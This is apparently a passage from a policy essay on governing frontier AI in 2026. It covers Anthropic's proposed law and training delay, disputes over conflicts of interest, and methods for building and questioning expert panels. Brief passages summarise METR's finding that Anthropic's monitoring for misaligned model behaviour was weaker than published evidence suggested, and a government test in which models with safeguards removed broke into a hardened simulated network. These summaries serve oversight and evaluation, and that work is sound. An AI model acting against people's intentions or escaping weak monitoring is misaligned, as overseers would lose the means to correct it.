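*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a possible US law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause.

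VandeHei and Allen read the essay and similar appeals from other companies as close to a confession. They noted that most businesses have fought limits on competition, while these companies were begging for them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but businesses making many small custom models cannot.

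Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a different objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. He argued that even a sincere Amodei should not set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

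These critics and admirers were mostly arguing about the request for a law, which would bind rivals too. The steps Anthropic took alone are better evidence. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for its first 14 days. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed to the staff moves as a further real sacrifice.

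Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research would continue. Both could be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the company's lead over its competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much extra time everyone else would have to prepare. A measure can use up much of a company's lead and still do little for the public.

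Lifland thought the 14-day wait would do more. He estimated that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their estimate is not independent of his. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14-day promise as far too small.

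Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have contributed, and the rise does not prove that Amodei expected it, but it makes the delay hard to call a sacrifice for shareholders. The kind of pause that Irving (2026) recommends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* would be a more convincing sacrifice. One company would stop all its frontier training runs, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume only if its rivals did not follow.

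*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei does not ask for this in his November essay. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points.

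The complaint about fixed costs persists. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations used to train a model. Leading models use about 100 times as many, so the cutoff could apply to companies far smaller than Anthropic. Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). A minister can test this claim by asking Anthropic whether it would support a higher cutoff, or public money to pay for small companies' audits. A refusal would not be conclusive, because users can sometimes download small models and remove their safeguards, which gives safety advocates their own reason to cover those models.

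Sacks should face the same questions. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes him as a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, and such investors may gain from lighter rules. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, more than a year before this plan existed. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might want to crush competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic. If critics would make the same charge about any proposal, it is weak evidence about this one. The objection to the cutoff is more useful because it is specific.

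### Leaving, and being made to leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose work helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that for a long time he had "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought AI was unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he called motivated reasoning. Few leading scientists have described their own bias so plainly. The admission is probably true because it reflects poorly on him, but his present view could still be biased.

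Bengio has a stake in where these researchers work, because some who take his advice could end up at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to build trustworthy AI. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Amodei, who argues that careful companies at the frontier lead the others to adopt better practices, is recruiting from the same pool. Each has a reason to believe his own theory. Better evidence would be cases in which a company changed a safety practice because employees objected internally or left.

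Joe Benton had done something similar before Bengio wrote. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. He was well placed to know how one safety team worked, but less well placed to compare all the companies. Giving up his job suggests that he meant what he wrote, but he was moving to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems and whose work matters more if he is right. As with the former security officials who came to defend encryption, people who stay or leave quietly get less attention than those who speak out.

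OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret, because each side has a reputation to protect. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 9 October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so.

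These accounts overlap. Korbak could have broken a rule about sensitive information by talking to METR, and the company could have enforced that rule more strictly because the talk was about safety. To find out, an investigator would need the written policy, the messages, and the company's response to similar breaches by people who were not raising safety concerns. A minister is unlikely to have any of this.

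The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues believe that, they will say less, whatever the real reason for the firings. A lack of public criticism from OpenAI staff after October 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than before that they are satisfied.

### Open-weight models

Companies that release open-weight models let anyone download and alter the numbers a model learned in training. Supporters value the freedom to build on these models, while critics fear that users will remove the safeguards. Either view can serve the interests of a speaker's employer.

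In July 2026, days before the employees' letter, nearly every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign, and Willison notes that it published its own position three days later. Anthropic stressed cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

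Sacks put competition first when he argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would hurt American developers (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He cited Cursor and Thinking Machines, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its sales. Companies that build on free models save money by using them. Since each side argues for what suits it, their motives are little help in deciding who is right. It is more useful to have someone without a product in the market test how much a given open model would help an attacker, compared with the closed models and other tools already available.

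Some Thinking Machines employees signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development, even though the company gains from open models. Signing the letter is compatible with supporting open models, because a rule could slow the most capable systems without restricting smaller open ones.

### Two accounts of the same events

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network was hardened and had no planted weakness. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

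OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported that rating. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to act against its interest, because it invites restrictions, but the claim can also be advertising, as Stenberg suspected the excitement over Mythos was. The institute does not sell the models, so its agreement makes that possibility less worrying, although a body set up to find risks may have its own reasons to report them.

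A bank that reads a one-word rating learns that a model is dangerous but not under what conditions. If it reads the institute's account of the test, it can ask how much its own defenders would have slowed the attack, which the test could not measure. A writer could alarm the bank by quoting the perfect record and the low price, or reassure it by quoting the missing defenders and the setup error, without writing anything false.

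Descriptions of the US government's export-control directive of June 2026 also differ depending on who gives them. One description is that it told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using a new model, which makes the problem one of access. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes the same episode as the government pulling Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, which puts the focus on the state stopping a product.

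Neither the government nor the company was neutral, since the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses and the company had sales to lose. Anthropic's public position on such powers is more mixed than one would expect from its interest in sales. Amodei's November plan would let the government block a release, but only through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants the United States to maintain export controls against China. A company that has just lost access to customers has an obvious reason to want due process, but so does anyone who worries that officials might misuse the power. The government could address that worry by publishing the evidence and criteria it used, or by showing them to a reviewer in confidence.

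### What METR learned from access

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders check its claims. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports.

That month METR (2026) published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. This danger differs from deliberate misuse, but the same method of checking would work for both.

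METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

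The difference in reasons matters because good safeguards might also work on the next model, whereas limited capability is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. Ortutay reports that METR later estimated, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A minister who had read only that the company and its reviewer agreed on "low" would not have known how soon to ask again.

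Sacks has questioned METR's independence, and METR now employs or is hiring people from the companies it reviews, including Benton. Karpf objects that METR lacks power. Bank examiners can change a bank's behaviour because the government can punish the bank, and METR has no such backing. Neither objection points to an obvious reason for METR to report that withheld evidence made Anthropic look worse, since METR depends on Anthropic for access. No outsider could have made that finding by questioning Anthropic's motives. When a company publishes a shortened risk report, a minister should ask someone who has read the full version whether the missing parts made the risk look higher or lower.

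## Choosing a panel and wording its questions

A government that convenes a panel can choose both the experts and the questions, whereas people who publish statements about AI choose their own topics. Each choice is easier to defend if the organisers make it before they know what the experts think, so they should take the steps in order.

Suppose a government must decide whether developers may publish the weights of AI models that are very good at finding software flaws. Some advisers want immediate release. Others want a 90-day wait so that defenders can use each model first. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

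### State the decision

The organisers begin by writing down the decision, the options, who will decide and when. For example, they might ask, "Should developers release at once, wait 90 days, or wait until an agency approves?" If they ask about a more general topic, such as "What are the risks of open models?", each expert will turn it into a different question.

A narrow statement produces advice the minister can use, but it may leave out a good option. Experts can suggest options nobody had considered if the statement is broad, though their answers may not be comparable. The organisers can get most of the benefits of both by drafting a narrow statement, showing it to a few people with opposing interests, and asking them only which options are missing.

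The organisers should also write down which answers would change the decision. If no plausible answer would, they don't need a panel. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy*, advises asking for experts' judgments only when the available research and analysis would still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. If the experts keep answering a different question, the organisers probably stated the decision badly.

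### List the vantage points and fix the seats

Next, the organisers list who can see something relevant, what each would gain or lose, and how each was trained.

| Vantage point | Access | Stake in the decision | Training | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Tests of unreleased models | Gain if open rivals face delays | Machine learning | 2 |
| Developers of open-weight models | How users adapt models | Lose from delays | Machine learning | 2 |
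| Cyber defence agency | Recent attacks | Blame for successful attacks | Security | 2 |
| Intelligence service | Foreign capabilities | May want to exploit unfixed flaws | Intelligence analysis | 2 |
| University researchers | Their own tests of public models | Need open models for research | Computer security | 3 |
| Software maintainers and hospital IT staff | Time needed to fix flaws | Do the repairs | Operations | 3 |
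| Civil-liberties lawyers | Complaints and court cases | Want limits on state control | Law | 2 |
| Superforecasters | Public evidence | Little | Forecasting | 2 |

Broad categories such as "industry" and "government" are easier to fill but can hide important differences. Here, companies that sell closed models and companies that release open ones would gain from opposite decisions, much as the FBI and CISA differed over encryption. If two people in the same row have opposite stakes or see very different evidence, the organisers should split the row.

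Organizers can allocate panel seats in proportion to the size of each profession or set a number for each vantage point. Proportional seats suit a survey meant to describe what people in a profession think. A panel meant to catch overlooked harms needs a minimum number of members from each vantage point, however small the profession.

A few people per row are enough for that. If each maintainer has a 60% chance of mentioning a certain problem, the chance that nobody mentions it is 40% with one maintainer, 16% with two and about 6% with three. These figures assume that the maintainers think independently, so they should come from different projects. Three people are far too few to show whether maintainers in general differ from academics.

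Organisers should decide how many seats each type of employer gets before recruiting, because some experts are much easier to find than others. Saeri and colleagues' panel, for example, had more than ten times as many experts from universities as from frontier AI companies. If an intelligence service declines to send anyone, its seats should stay empty and the panel's report should say so, because giving them to more academics would hide the gap.

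### Exclude, balance or hear as witnesses

A person has a conflict of interest when their private interests compete with their professional duty. Before appointing anyone, the organisers should ask about pay, shares, grants, job offers, past employers and any views the person has stated publicly on the decision. They should also ask about contracts or secrecy rules that limit what the person may say, since these can distort advice even from someone with no money at stake.

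Organisers can then exclude experts with conflicts of interest, balance them against people with opposing interests, or hear them as witnesses who don't vote.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, generally exclude people with relevant financial conflicts from study committees, unless they judge a conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly. They treat strong opinions differently, and may appoint people with opposing views to the same committee. Excluding people with financial conflicts protects a panel's credibility and is simple to explain. But on a dual-use AI panel, it would rule out most people who have tested unreleased models, because they work for the companies that make them. It also wouldn't address biases unrelated to money, such as a security official's fear of blame.

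The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers most committees that advise US agencies, requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". An agency may appoint a person as a representative, who openly speaks for an industry or another group, or as a special government employee, who gives independent judgment and must obey federal conflict-of-interest law unless the agency grants a waiver. A balanced panel keeps the insiders' knowledge and includes people able to challenge each side. But one side's bias may be stronger than the other's, and the panel may turn into a negotiation in which members vote for their employers' interests whatever the evidence.

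The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, uses the witness model when it judges whether something causes cancer. Experts who have important knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists". They may contribute to the discussion, but they don't write the text on cancer data or take part in the final classification. The panel still gets much of their knowledge, but they can choose what to reveal, and a confident witness may sway members who know less. One warning sign is a final report that repeats a witness's figures when no member has checked them.

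For the decision on open models, the best arrangement is probably for the four developers to serve as witnesses and the other 14 experts to vote, because the developers' companies would gain or lose money directly. Developers of both open and closed models would testify, because hearing only from sellers of closed models would tilt the evidence even if no developer voted. Osterholm made a similar complaint about the experts who briefed the NSABB on bird flu.

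### When disclosure makes advice worse

All of these rules depend on people declaring their interests, and many organisations require nothing more. But a declaration alone can leave the person taking advice worse off, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, estimators judged the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Estimators earned money for accuracy, but advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimates were too high. When the researchers disclosed the conflict, advisers exaggerated more, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

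Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the estimator guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $30, the estimator takes off $5 and guesses $25. The estimator has become more suspicious and less accurate. (These figures are invented to show the mechanism.)

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel less obliged to hold back once the listener "has been warned". The same researchers examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), where advisers helped people estimate house prices and again gave more inflated advice after disclosure.

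Listeners find it hard to discount advice because a number can influence them even when they know it is useless. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and their answers were biased towards that year.

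Disclosure can also put social pressure on people to follow the advice, because rejecting it may look like an accusation. This pressure falls when people can reject the advice out of the adviser's sight (Cain and Banker, 2020, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*).

Later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker review three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when professional norms told advisers to put clients first.

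Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to see. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, so advice outside the range was plainly a lie. Real advisers often face questions with several defensible answers, and many sincerely believe the one that suits them. Church and Kuang acknowledged that, outside the laboratory, a listener may not know whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck. Cain had some stake in the dispute because he was defending his own earlier experiments, although the article declares no conflicts. His argument about deniability still holds up, because readers can check it against the experiments' designs.

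Reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar market in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the effects of a conflict of interest, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Advice on dual-use AI resembles the original experiments more than the favourable ones, because a forecast about cyberattacks in 2030 will go unchecked for years, and by then its author can blame any error on unforeseen events. Organisers still need to know about conflicts of interest to decide who votes, but they have reason to do more than announce them. Voting members could give private estimates before and after a conflicted witness testifies, so that nobody has to reject the advice in front of the witness. The organisers could also check how much the panel's estimates changed and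 ask whether the evidence justified the change.

Candidates who learn the rules before they are appointed can still sell shares or turn down a consulting contract. But some may rearrange their affairs so that an interest falls just outside what the disclosure form covers. If nearly everyone declares nothing, the form is probably too narrow, and the organisers could add a question about any other interests a critic would want to know about.

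### Questions that choose the harm

Even a well-chosen panel will give slanted answers if the questions adopt one group's framing. Two surveys of AI researchers show how much the results depend on who chooses the harm to ask about.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and about half gave 5% or more (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk.

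Both results could be true of the same people, even though they look contradictory, because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts picked a harm and asked how likely it was, while the UCL team asked which harm worried people most. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of widespread AI-enabled fraud at 90%. All of them would count towards the AI Impacts figure. If asked for their main worry, 97 might name fraud or another harm they consider nearly certain, and three might name extinction because it would be so much worse.

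The AI Impacts respondents had other worries too. When the survey listed 11 possible problems, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

Some of the gap also comes from how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about control, advanced AI and disempowerment separately from existential risk, while AI Impacts' wording covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Even combined, those four UCL categories made up at most about 10% of answers. The surveys also reached different people at different times, so wording is not the only difference between them.

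Someone who sees only the AI Impacts figure could conclude that extinction is what researchers worry about most, while someone who sees only the UCL figure could conclude that nearly all of them dismiss it. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the attention paid to existential risk, but a low ranking doesn't show that researchers think the probability is low. Their better point is that asking everyone for the same probability hides the variety of researchers' concerns.

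Organisers can avoid the problem by asking panellists the open question first: "What could go wrong if developers release these models at once?" They can then ask for probabilities of specific harms, including some that only one group mentioned. In the opposite order, panellists would answer the open question with the organisers' list already in mind.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He wanted a careful analysis of risks instead.

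Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist and a 10% chance that they would be disastrous if they did. The researcher would answer 10% to a question that assumed the machines existed, but their overall estimate would be 5%. A reader who missed the assumption would think the researcher's estimate was twice as high as it is. This objection applies to AI Impacts' general question about good and bad outcomes, but not to the three questions specifically about extinction, which were about "future AI advances" or systems and didn't state that assumption.

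Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take existential risk seriously. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she added that the invitation had not mentioned risk. Respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as the whole group, 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not produced by highly worried researchers responding at a higher rate. It is weaker evidence that 5% is accurate, because someone who has barely considered a danger may pick that number because the question makes it sound plausible.

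AI Impacts' results also contain an inconsistency that a panel could have caught. One version of the extinction question covered any future AI advances, and another covered only people losing control of AI systems. The second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. Yet 51% of those asked about loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about AI in general. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the narrower question should have received lower answers. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

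### Small changes that moved the answer

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do all human work, wording the question once in terms of every task and once in terms of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should have been close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are 69 years apart. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people who got the version about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates.

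The answer format also mattered. The estimated time until there was a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks was 17 years when AI Impacts asked for the number of years, but 34 when it specified the years and asked for the probabilities.

In a more extreme case from 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a person who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would sooner enter 0 or 1 than 5. These objections are reasonable, but the result still shows that a panel should not rely on a single format for questions about very rare events.

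A large survey can give each wording to a random half of its respondents, as AI Impacts did. A panel of 18 is too small for that, but its organisers can ask each person both versions, some days apart, and have them explain any large difference. Organisers should also test the questions beforehand on one person from each vantage point, asking them to say aloud what they think each question means. If a lawyer and an engineer understand a question differently, it needs rewording.

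### A predicted vote reported as a probability

LEAP's first report presented its 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability, but respondents had predicted what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", "moderate" or "slow" as the best description when 2030 came. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

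Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to say it happened if it does and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The average expected vote is then 20% × 90% + 80% × 10% = 26%, while the most likely vote is 10%. The same belief could produce an answer of 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on how the panellist read the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it.

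Nobody can score a forecast about something as vague as "rapid progress", so the institute sensibly asked about the panel's votes, which it can count in 2030. By early December 2025 it had corrected the report to describe the figure as a share of panellists, but the correction can't recover what each person meant. The institute could have avoided this problem by asking panellists separately for their own probability and for the vote they expected.

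Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. In the slowest one, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents had no option for less progress. A co-author of the report replied that respondents could choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. This disagreement about where "slow" begins is a reason to prefer asking about a measurable event. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in a later LEAP round, asking when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours.

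### Splitting a loaded question

A minister worried about open-weight models might ask, "How likely is it that reckless releases of open models will cause a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack by 2030, and how should we stop them?"

"Reckless" is a judgment made before anyone has given evidence. "Open models" limits the question to one source of risk, so an expert who expects attackers to use a stolen closed model has no good way to answer. "Catastrophic" and "AI-enabled" are too vague, and "stop them" excludes the option of allowing the releases. An expert who answers "20%" might be agreeing with any part of the question.

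Separate questions are longer but much easier to interpret:

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Event | What is the probability that at least one cyberattack between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 will cause direct losses of $10 billion or more, as judged by an assessor named in advance? |
| Cause | If such an attack happens, what is the probability that an AI system found the flaw or carried out the break-in? Would the model most likely be open, closed or stolen? |
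| Effect of the rule | What would your answer to the event question be if developers had to wait 90 days before releasing the weights? |
| Value | How much delay for legitimate users would be worth accepting to lower the chance of such an attack by one percentage point? |
| Policy | Would you choose immediate release, a 90-day wait, agency approval or something else? What evidence would change your mind? |

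Suppose an expert puts the chance of the attack at 10%, and the chance that AI would play a part in such an attack at 60%. The chance of an attack involving AI is then 6%. The same expert, when asked about the effect of the rule, says that a 90-day wait would lower the overall chance from 10% to 9%, because attackers have other models and methods. The wait would therefore prevent only one of the six percentage points of risk that involve AI. Another expert may think that the wait would deprive defenders of a useful tool and raise the overall chance to 11%, which would have been hard to express in answer to the original question.

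The expected saving from a one-percentage-point reduction is at least $100 million (1% of $10 billion). Experts can help estimate that saving, but they have no special authority to decide whether it justifies the cost to researchers and small companies. Answers to the value question show the minister where advisers' priorities differ.

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes errors in thinking from motivational bias. Breaking a question into parts helps with some errors in thinking. It is less reliable against motivational bias, because an expert who wants a delay can adjust the answer to each part to support it. This makes the reasons behind each answer important.

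### Private answers and shared reasons

Each expert answers the questions alone before any discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, a structured method (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. They should also write down their reasons, the evidence they relied on, and whether others can see that evidence.

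Complete anonymity would encourage candour, but the organisers could not check whether answers differ by vantage point. Publishing names would make experts accountable, but might silence an employee who fears dismissal. A good compromise is for one organiser to keep the list of names while everyone else sees only codes. In a small panel, codes may not conceal identities, because an answer that mentions an unreleased model suggests that the expert works for a developer. The organiser may need to edit such details and check the edited version with the expert. Nearly identical wording from two employees of one company suggests that the company coordinated their replies.

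The groups then examine one another's reasons. A face-to-face meeting is quick and lets people clear up misunderstandings, but senior or forceful members can dominate it. A written exchange is slower but gives quieter members more room. The organisers could start in writing and meet only to discuss the points still in dispute. Someone from another group should restate each argument until the person who made it accepts the summary. This quickly shows whether the groups are arguing about the same thing.

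Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) argue in *Why They Disagree* that different kinds of disagreement need different treatment. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then looked for where optimists and pessimists first disagreed.

In disputes over existential risk, about 40% of those points concerned causes and 26% forecasts. Present facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%. In disputes over jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half. Values and definitions seemed more prominent in disputes over AI companionship, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The guests were not a representative group of experts, and the analysis did not cover dual-use risk separately. Its categories are still useful for running a panel:

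- If experts disagree about a fact, someone should look it up or collect the data.
- If they disagree about a forecast, they should name evidence due soon that would change their estimates.
- If they disagree about a cause, they should design a test, such as comparing attacks made with and without the model.
- If they disagree about a definition, the organisers should rewrite the question.
- If they disagree about values, the panel should describe the choice and leave it to the minister.

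Koçak and colleagues inferred that speakers had left about 42% of their value premises unstated. A facilitator should therefore ask experts directly what they are trying to protect. If two people keep exchanging technical evidence and neither changes their mind, their real disagreement may be about who should bear the burden.

Finally, each expert answers the same questions again in private and explains any change. The IDEA protocol doesn't require consensus, though some organisers push for it because a single conclusion is easier to present. Keeping both rounds of answers is more informative and provides the before-and-after record that the National Research Council's cryptography committee lacked.

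A second round can be useful even if estimates barely move. Eight weeks of debate between people worried about AI and sceptics hardly changed their forecasts, but it clarified why they differed. A sudden convergence is more suspicious. If an intelligence official lowers an estimate from 10% to 6% after learning how quickly hospitals can install fixes, the minister can check that reason. But if six people move to the chair's figure and none can say why, the organisers should keep those six people's first answers and find out what happened in the meeting.

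## Combining the answers

The organisers have to turn the experts' dozens of probabilities into advice on one decision. Most people would average them, but different kinds of average can lead to opposite decisions. Which kind to use depends on the kinds of error the experts make.

### Shared, group and individual errors

Errors in small probabilities are easier to compare on the log-odds scale, which converts a probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 3% has about −3.5 and 1% has about −4.6. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which turns 1% into 2.7% and 50% into 73%.

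On this scale, a simple model of one expert's answer is:

expert's log-odds = best answer + shared error + group error + individual error

The best answer is the one that someone with all the evidence, and the skill to use it, would give. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of a major AI-enabled attack on hospitals next year. If everyone relies on attack figures from before the newest models, the whole panel shares an error. If the company experts have all seen the same misleadingly reassuring internal test, they have a group error in addition to the shared one. A lawyer who forgets that private clinics count as hospitals makes an individual error.

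Individual errors point in different directions, so averaging over more people shrinks them. Group errors cancel only against those of other groups, so a panel drawn from three groups has only three group errors to average, however many people it includes. Averaging does not reduce the error that everyone shares. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that this is true of the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme answers. If every answer rises by one unit, all three rise by one unit too.

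A shared error is also hard to notice, because the people who share it agree with one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured shared error in language models, which can be asked the same question hundreds of times. They collected 2.5 million estimates of quantities with known values from 15 fairly small models. For the typical model, 91% of the variance in its errors was shared by all its answers to a question, and averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged.

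People in different jobs vary much more than copies of a program, so those percentages don't apply to a human panel. But Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that accurate models tended to be wrong together, and that people showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. An organiser should therefore not assume that a panel has become more accurate because its members have converged.

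### Forty experts may be worth three

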